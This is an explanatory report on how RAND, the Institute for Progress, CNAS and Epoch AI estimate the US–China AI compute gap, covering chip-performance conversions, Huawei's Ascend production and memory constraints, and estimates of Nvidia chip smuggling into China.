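# Estimates of the China–US AI Compute Gap by RAND, the Institute for Progress and CNAS

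## Who makes these estimates and how different chips are put on one scale

The AI compute gap between the United States and China is the difference in the computing power the two countries have for training and running AI models. That power comes from specialised chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese firms have responded by making their own chips, buying weaker American ones legally and smuggling in stronger ones. No public register shows how many chips China gets in each of these ways, so researchers estimate the totals from factory capacity, company accounts, court cases and press reports. The American think tanks RAND, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have done much of this work.

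### The researchers

Lennart Heim led RAND's research on compute. He worked there from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, and has since been an independent researcher. Saif Khan, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Georgia Adamson produced the estimates at the Institute for Progress (IFP). Their main figures appeared in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), in October, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), in December. Hopper is a generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, and Blackwell is a newer one. Erich Grunewald and Fist wrote CNAS's smuggling studies, including *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

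These researchers generally favour export controls. Heim listed several failures in how the US government had run the controls but still called them "a valuable strategic tool" in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The IFP team wants to block more sales of chipmaking machines to China, and Grunewald and Fist asked Congress to raise the budget of the bureau that enforces the rules by 64 percent. It is hard to say which way such views would bias the estimates, if at all. An advocate of tighter rules can cite a wide gap as a sign that the controls work, or a large smuggling estimate as a sign that chips are getting past them.

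The teams overlap, which matters when comparing their results. *Tim Fist*, a short biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists him at both IFP and CNAS. IFP's smuggling scenarios start from the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, so the two organisations' smuggling figures amount to one estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that published its own counts in 2026, provides an outside check that is only partly independent. Heim co-founded the group, and it thanks Khan for feedback on its study of Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips.

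### What a chip contains and what Washington restricts

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or two large processor dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model and feed it to the processors quickly. Each stack is a pile of thin memory dies. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has one processor die and five HBM stacks, while the B300, its 2025 flagship, has two dies and eight stacks. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also combines two processor dies with HBM. The usual design needs both processor dies and HBM, so whichever is scarcer limits the number of finished chips.

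Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor dies for the vast majority of American AI chips. Their HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. China's counterparts are SMIC for processor dies and CXMT for memory, and both lag. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation of chips. CXMT made almost no HBM before 2026. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies memory and photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, as the hard bottlenecks.

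US policy is one reason for the lag. The US acted in 2018 to keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China. In 2022 it banned sales of leading AI chips to China, but errors in the first rules' specifications let Nvidia keep selling slightly altered versions. It added controls on HBM in December 2024. A month later, after TSMC had produced dies for Huawei through a proxy company, the US issued a rule requiring TSMC and other contract manufacturers to check their customers more closely.

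The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers. Some direct sales to China remain possible. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but no chips had shipped by May, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

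### From chips to H100-equivalents

The control rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and IFP borrowed that number for its estimates. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths, usually 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers allow faster but coarser arithmetic. Total processing performance (TPP) combines speed and length:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the largest product of speed and bit length. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs 989 trillion, which gives almost the same product because doubling the bit length halves the speed. For densely built chips, the licensing threshold is a TPP of 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's.

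With a TPP for every chip, a mixed fleet turns into a single figure. The usual yardsticks are the H100 and the B300.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,400 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 at 16 bits | 12,000 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
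| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,800 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 3.8 | 1 |

One million Ascend 910Cs have a combined TPP of 12 billion. That equals about 760,000 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, or 200,000 B300s, at 60,000 each. The second figure makes the same fleet sound much less impressive, and a reader who misses the unit can find a disagreement where there is none. For example, Heim put the roughly 3 million dies that TSMC made for Huawei at about 1 million H100s, while the Institute for Progress put 2.9 million such dies at 290,000 B300-equivalents. At 3.8 H100s to a B300, the Institute's figure is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is close to Heim's.

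Raw unit counts are a worse measure of compute. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses smaller processor dies than the 910C and has two-thirds of its TPP. If Huawei replaced every 910C with a 950, it would need to ship 50% more chips to supply the same total TPP.

Some recent figures are given in electrical power rather than chip counts. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Converting this to H100-equivalents depends on which chips use the power. At the maximum power that IFP lists for servers, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s or 800,000 B300s. By TPP, that is 1.2 million to 3 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for cooling.

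### Where the common scale goes wrong

The B300's 60,000 is the weakest entry in the table because it is based on the chip's speed at 4 bits, a format the H100 lacks. At 8 bits, which both chips support, IFP's server specifications imply about 4,500 trillion operations per second for a B300. By that measure a B300 is worth 2.3 H100s, compared with 3.8 by TPP.

Which figure is fairer depends on how developers use the chip. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic to speed up training on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's researchers had successfully trained a model in 4-bit, but it was small, with 12 billion parameters, and most developers still trained in 16-bit formats. For inference, which means running a finished model, Hopper chips can store the model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives them much of the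 benefit without 4-bit circuits. On that evidence, 2.3 was the better figure for 2025. That may change, because OpenAI, xAI and Meta all had chips that could take advantage of 4-bit arithmetic once someone learned how.

The choice makes little difference to Chinese chips when the unit is the H100, since a million 910Cs equal about 760,000 H100s either way. But when the unit is the B300, measuring at 8 bits raises the same million from 200,000 B300-equivalents to about 330,000. IFP changed its method for this reason. In October it estimated the American advantage in compute made in 2026 at 31 to 1 by TPP, assuming no exports and no smuggling. In December it gave a range, from 21 to 1 at 8 bits to 49 to 1 if companies could use Blackwell's full 4-bit speed. The October figure falls between the two because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

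Epoch AI also reports H100-equivalents, but it calculates them by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. For the 910C, which has no native 8-bit floating-point format, it uses 16-bit speeds. A million B300s are therefore about 3.8 million H100-equivalents on IFP's scale and 2.3 million on Epoch's. Comparing an American total on one scale with a Chinese total on the other gives a wrong ratio.

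TPP also causes errors because it omits memory speed. During inference, when a model writes its answer, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, or fragment of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100 by TPP, yet the Institute for Progress says it outperforms the H100 at inference. A 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second to and from memory and a B300 moves 8, so by memory speed a 910C is two-fifths of a B300, twice its share by TPP.

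Software has the opposite effect. Nvidia's programming tools are far more mature than Huawei's, and software can outweigh differences in hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run. IFP adds that Huawei's systems malfunction more often, especially in large clusters. None of these estimates lowers the Chinese total to account for such problems. An H100-equivalent made up of Ascends is therefore probably worth less than a real H100 for training, but it is less clear whether it is worth less or more for inference.

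### Stock, flow and whose chips count

Published estimates of the gap also differ in what they compare. Some compare stocks, meaning all the compute each country holds at a given date. Heim's shares from spring 2025, 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China, compare stocks and imply a ratio of a little over six to one. Other estimates, such as IFP's 31 to 1, compare flows, the compute each country adds in a year. Both figures can be right, because China's stock still includes chips it bought or hoarded before each new rule closed off a way to get them.

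A large gap in the compute added each year soon produces a large gap in total installed compute. IFP estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips installed worldwide at the end of 2024 came to 1.02 million B300-equivalents, and that Nvidia made more than twice that amount, 2.31 million, in 2025 alone.

Smuggling figures need the same care. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The CNAS median of 10 percent is the smuggled share of the training compute that China acquired during 2024. The difference between the two percentages is by itself little evidence of whether smuggling grew, because the first covers China's total stock and the second covers only one year's additions.

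Many comparisons concern worldwide output, wherever the chips end up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reaches 4 percent for the same year on what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei. IFP estimates that Nvidia accounts for about 63 percent of American output, so 4 percent of Nvidia's output is about 2.5 percent of the American total. Some of that total goes abroad, and IFP assumes that American buyers get three-quarters of the US chips that do not go to China.

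Sales inside China show almost the reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes Huawei as on course to dominate the domestic market while Nvidia's share collapses. Huawei can win nearly every order Nvidia has lost in China and still make a small fraction of Nvidia's compute, because Nvidia sells the rest of its chips elsewhere.

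## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

An Ascend 910C needs two working processor dies, eight stacks of HBM and a packaging step that joins them without damage. Huawei has obtained dies from TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, and memory, some of it smuggled, from a wider mix of sources. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips, partly because they count different combinations of these parts.

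### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's proxy at TSMC was a company called Sophgo, through which it bought roughly $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies, according to Epoch AI. In his RAND commentary, Heim blamed TSMC for lacking "basic due diligence". Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the haul at 2.9 million dies. At two per chip, the arithmetic is short:

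2.9 million dies ÷ 2 = 1.45 million 910Cs

1.45 million × 0.76 = 1.1 million H100-equivalents

Heim's estimate of about 1 million leaves little room for chips lost in packaging. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, 2.9 million dies yield 1.09 million chips, or about 830,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS started from a lower die count. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says government officials had told CSIS that Huawei had acquired more than 2 million dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs before losses.

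In March 2025, Heim forecast that about 1 million H100-equivalents could appear within the year. Huawei's production was slower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 tally based on Epoch AI's data, estimates that Huawei has made roughly 600,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 650,000 910Cs since the start of 2024. Together they are equivalent to 700,000 H100s.

Those chips contain 1.9 million dies. If a quarter of the chips of each model failed during packaging, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies to make them. Huawei could therefore have made every Ascend chip in the tally from the TSMC dies, with some left over.

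Teardowns of the chips are consistent with this. The US government, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained samples of the 910B and 910C, and all of them had TSMC dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. A 910C teardown that Notebookcheck reported also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress concluded from such teardowns that China might not yet have made any Ascend chips domestically in volume. Nearly a year later, the only teardown Epoch AI cited was still of a 910C. For the newer 950PR, one of two versions of the Ascend 950, it relied on a "purported image".

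### Dies from SMIC

The Institute for Progress measured China's own capacity by comparing factories that can make dies at the 7-nanometre level or better. In 2025, it calculated, the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times as much of this capacity as China. The figure adjusts for quality by crediting each wafer with the transistors it can hold. SMIC fits 89 million into a square millimetre on the Institute's numbers, and TSMC's processes fit between 114 million and 313 million. With the Institute's assumed mix of processes, an average foreign wafer is worth a little under two of SMIC's, so the lead in raw wafers is roughly 20 to 1. (The shares in that mix add up to 107 percent, but correcting them barely changes the result.)

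The Institute then adjusted for yield. Two reports put the share of Ascend dies that work at 5 percent and 20 percent, and it took the average, 12.5. For Nvidia's Blackwell it assumed 60 percent:

60 ÷ 12.5 = 4.8

35 to 38 × 4.8 = 168 to 182

It rounds this to an advantage of 170 to 180 times. The answer depends heavily on the averaging. At a 20 percent yield the advantage falls to about 110 times, and at 5 percent it exceeds 400. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, reports that Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, thought SMIC's yield was about 30 percent, which would lower the advantage to about 75 times. The calculation also applies the yield of very large Ascend dies to all of SMIC's advanced wafers, although most of them carry smaller phone processors, which fail less often.

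Size matters because a single flaw can spoil a die, and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−flaws per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips worked, the same density of flaws would leave 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The formula gives 18 percent for the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimetres each, and 35 percent for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. On these assumptions, a wafer of 950 dies supplies more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies, though each finished 950 is less powerful. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

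Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity no longer limited Ascend production. They expected SMIC to be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. They thought a single-digit percentage of this capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies. That looks about right for a year's output at a 30 percent yield. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, and about 24 of them would work, so a million working dies would take about 3,500 wafers a month.

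The claim holds even at the lower yield of 12.5 percent, which gives ten good dies per wafer. Making a million 910Cs a year would then take about 17,000 wafers a month, over a third of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. That is a large share, but possible if SMIC made fewer phone chips. The Institute's ratio and the SemiAnalysis argument are therefore compatible, since China can be far behind the United States in making processor dies and still make more than it has memory for.

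The Ascend 950 will be the better test of how many dies SMIC can make. Its dies are a different size from those Huawei got from TSMC in 2024, so Huawei cannot build it from leftover TSMC dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship about a million 950s in 2026, which would require more than 2 million new dies, probably from SMIC. A teardown could confirm that SMIC made them.

### Memory

Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the meantime, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for 1.6 million chips.

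Some HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. The same authors described a scheme in which suppliers attached working HBM to non-functional chips, so that the memory could enter China as part of another product. They named two firms, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, and believed that this route had closed after they exposed it. Epoch AI nevertheless includes smuggled HBM in its model for 2026. It infers the quantity from unusual jumps in the two firms' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative".

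China's own supply is small. CXMT made perhaps 40,000 stacks in 2025, enough for 5,000 chips. For 2026 the Institute for Progress used a forecast of 2.2 million stacks:

2.2 million ÷ 8 = 275,000 910Cs

275,000 × 0.2 = 55,000 B300-equivalents

This is the maximum number of 910Cs with Chinese memory, assuming that no other company gets any of CXMT's output. The same supply could be enough for 550,000 of the 950DT, the HBM version of the Ascend 950, because each has only four stacks.

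Patel and colleagues reached almost the same answer, about 2 million stacks and 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the Institute took its 2.2 million from SemiAnalysis. Grunewald's guess was much higher, at about 7 million stacks. Epoch AI's estimate is lower. It also starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, but it treats them as rates reached only at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with domestic HBM by three quarters, to 240,000 950DTs. Those chips need just under a million stacks, including some from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

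The effect of the HBM shortage on Huawei's output depends on how many dies it leaves unused. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026 instead of 300,000. The 2026 comparison assumes no smuggling and no substitute for HBM, but Huawei has since found a substitute.

### What the forecasts for 2025 counted

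In October 2025 the Institute for Progress collected five estimates of Huawei's production that year, from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and the US Department of Commerce. Converted by TPP, they ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 4 percent of what American companies would make.

The Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). If all were 910Cs, that would be 40,000 B300-equivalents. In August, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim compared the 200,000 figure with about 10 million American chips. He gave HBM shortages and poor packaging yields as reasons for the low Chinese total.

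SemiAnalysis gave the highest estimate, 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Its count explicitly includes every Ascend that Huawei assembled, whether TSMC or SMIC made the dies, and Patel and colleagues dismissed Kessler's figure of 200,000 as "significantly off the mark". Kessler may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would make the two figures easier to reconcile, because Huawei already had enough TSMC dies and foreign memory for far more than 200,000 chips. But his reported wording, about what China was capable of producing, leaves this unclear.

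Of the five estimates, SemiAnalysis's was closest to the later count. In September 2026 Epoch AI put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 units, again including those with foreign parts. If about 610,000 of them were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs, they come to roughly 140,000 B300-equivalents, close to the top of the Institute's range. Rakesh's forecast at Mizuho, which was not among the five, was also close, at more than 700,000 units.

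Other published figures were much lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascends. In December 2025, CFR still presented 800,000, double the highest public estimate, as an aggressive scenario. CFR had earlier attributed to SemiAnalysis a 2025 forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, similar to what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026.

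### Production in 2026

The Institute for Progress used two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall to 62,000 B300-equivalents as foreign memory ran out, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. The Institute put this range at 1 to 2 percent of American production, and Feith (2026) repeated that share in testimony to the US Senate in June.

Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100s or about 230,000 B300s. The B300 figure is more than 40 percent above the top of the Institute's range. The next table lists Epoch AI's unit counts and roughly converts them, counting a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as three-quarters.

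| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left in Huawei's stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only the chips in the third row use Chinese HBM, and they come to about 32,000 B300-equivalents. The Institute's ceiling for such chips was 55,000, which was too high. The production that the low forecasts missed was of chips that use other memory.

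Huawei had some foreign HBM left over from 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of those, including stacks lost in packaging, leaving 2.8 million for 2026. After further packaging losses, that is enough for 280,000 910Cs. Smuggled HBM used in 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000.

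The 950PR accounts for half of the units. Patel and colleagues had considered using slower memory to get around the HBM shortage, but judged it unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei appears to have used it anyway in the 950PR, a chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves, so slow memory hinders it less than it hinders generating the answer. The evidence that the 950PR lacks HBM is indirect. In the image Epoch AI examined, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM, and the chip entered mass production when CXMT was making very little HBM.

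This also means that the 880,000 figure flatters Huawei somewhat, since half the units have only half the memory bandwidth of a 910C.

Two press reports offer a check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship that many, although Epoch AI may have known about the report when it made its estimate. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei expected AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Dividing these revenues by Epoch AI's unit counts gives an average of $8,000 a chip in 2026, down from $9,400 in 2025. A fall makes sense if Huawei is switching to smaller dies and cheaper memory. But $8,000 is hard to reconcile with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, so either that price or the number of chips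 may be too high. The revenue forecast may also be too low, since Huawei based it on the orders it had in the spring.

The higher count does little to close the gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's expected output is also higher. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while the Institute's figures implied 16.5 million. Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of Epoch AI's total for Nvidia, and reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Institute's figures implied a share of 1.4 to 3.7 percent, so its estimate of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's held up much better than its forecast of Huawei's production.

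### When the stockpile runs out

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as China produced, worth more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would rise to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

By 2028, memory would explain less of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 times to 9 times because its chips improve faster. Multiplying these ratios gives a compute gap of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

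In an optimistic calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China expands its HBM production eighteenfold from the end of 2026 and that Huawei doubles the performance of its chips with each generation. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Huawei's chips may improve faster than this, since the company presented a faster roadmap in September 2026 that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Somala and Bye (2026) take that roadmap into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* but still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030.

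## How many Nvidia chips reach China by smuggling

Huawei makes too few chips to meet Chinese demand, so some companies in China buy banned Nvidia chips from smugglers. Estimates of this trade start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of banned chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would enter China that year. They expected thousands to tens of thousands a year if Chinese buyers made a serious effort. Their simulations produced a wider range, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The top of that range would be about 4 percent of all AI chips made worldwide in 2025.

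By June 2025 the two researchers thought a serious smuggling effort was under way. Under their earlier model, such an effort had an even chance of bringing more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their new median estimate for that year was about 140,000.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Some evidence in the 2025 paper gives reasons to expect smuggling but doesn't show how much occurs. China has a long record of acquiring restricted American technology, and its AI developers strongly prefer American chips. CNAS found only two models trained on Chinese chips among 22 notable models developed only in China.

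Other evidence comes with numbers. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Fist and Grunewald also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the others:

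57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

The paper rounds this to 100,000 but calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The sum assumes that sellers who did not state their stock had as much as those who did. Some listings may be fake, while the largest deals probably never appear on public websites.

The estimate of 140,000 comes from a separate model with two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors in China sell chips that intermediaries bought in other countries. In the other, cloud companies outside China order chips in bulk and pass some of them on.

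| Route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small vendors | Number of vendors | 38 to 150 |
| Small vendors | Chips sold per vendor each month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud companies | Number of companies | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies | Chips ordered per company each year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies | Share passed on to China | 40 to 99 percent |

Fist and Grunewald used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input and multiplies the values to get a total. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the vendor route was in large-scale use and a 20 percent chance that both routes were. For the remaining 5 percent, they assumed that the framework was wrong and added random noise. The result is a distribution of possible totals rather than a count of known cases, and most of the totals include smuggling that nobody has reported. The median is the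 middle of these simulated totals.

The vendor route supplies most of that median. On a ratio scale, the middle of the first range is about 75 vendors and the middle of the second is about 130 chips a month:

75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor. The top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. The bottom, 17 chips a month, matches the average of about 200 a year that Fist and Grunewald calculated from news reports. If 70 vendors each sold that many, the total would be 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. The median therefore depends on the researchers' choice of a higher range, which they reasonably based on reports of single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and the possibility that the largest operations had escaped notice.

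The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It acknowledges that its model probably understates the difficulties of smuggling because it focuses on how smuggling could succeed.

Smuggled chips would then have supplied 1 to 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent, and 1 to 30 percent of the inference compute, with a median of 6 percent. The inference share is probably lower because China also legally bought about a million H20s, which are much better at inference than at training. The comparison also includes 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910Cs that Huawei could build from its TSMC dies. Huawei assembled most of its 910Cs in 2025, so the smuggled share of the compute that China could use in 2024 was probably higher than these medians.

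### From 140,000 chips to 4 percent of US output

The Institute for Progress needed a smuggling figure for 2026 and derived it from the CNAS median. It assumed that all 140,000 chips were H100s. It put Nvidia's 2024 output at 554,000 B300-equivalents and Nvidia's share of American output at 60 percent:

140,000 ÷ 3.8 = 37,000 B300-equivalents smuggled

554,000 ÷ 0.6 = 923,000 B300-equivalents of US output

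37,000 ÷ 923,000 = 4 percent

A smuggling rate of 4 percent, applied to a forecast US output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, gives 276,000 B300-equivalents smuggled to China. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 best case for smugglers is now close to a standard assumption.

The calculation assumes that smuggling grows as fast as American production, or more than sevenfold in two years. Smugglers could achieve much of that growth by switching to better chips. They would need to move about twice as many chips as in 2024 if all were B300s, but over a million if all were H100s.

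The assumption that every chip was an H100 also raises the result. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, according to Epoch AI, so the median equals 103,000 H100-equivalents. Using this number would lower the smuggled share to 3 percent and the 2026 figure to about 200,000 B300-equivalents.

The original estimate behind the 4 percent figure also has a wide range. Epoch AI gives the CNAS model's 90 percent interval as 20,000 to 800,000 chips, which is 0.6 to 23 percent of US output by the same calculation.

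### Epoch AI's total through 2025

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. One estimate started with chips that had gone missing or that smugglers had allegedly diverted on the way to legitimate buyers. The other started with sales by resellers in China. Every smuggled chip should go through both diversion and resale, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Documented smuggling allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China, but explicitly traces only $510 million of them there.

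The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centres. The other 50,000 are equal in computing power to about 111,000 H100s because most appear to be Blackwells. The missing chips make up 37 percent of Megaspeed's imports, slightly below the smallest share that CNAS assumed a cloud company would pass on.

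Epoch AI does not assume that all these chips reached China. In its simulations, between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrive, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 189,000 H100-equivalents. Two further adjustments, for the accuracy of the reports (about 80 percent) and for the share of smuggling that anyone detects (about 25 percent), give a rough version of the estimate:

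189,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 600,000

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough version produces nearly the same range, from 190,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling to 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. The detection rate therefore has the most influence on the estimate, and Epoch AI based its figure of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

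The resale estimate uses CNAS's range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and nearly the same range of sales per vendor. For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also allows for larger sellers from April to July, when the US had blocked sales of the H20 and the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on diversions, gives the published median of 660,000 and a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either original interval partly because averaging random draws cancels out some of their extremes, which the analysts had no new evidence to rule out.

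China also bought legally or produced domestically about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so at the median estimate, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's compute. Their share would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and well over half at the high end.

The 660,000 is a cumulative total, so the next table splits it by year to compare it with the CNAS figure. For 2025, the table uses a ChinaTalk estimate by Aqib Zakaria, who projected the CNAS figure forward.

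| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

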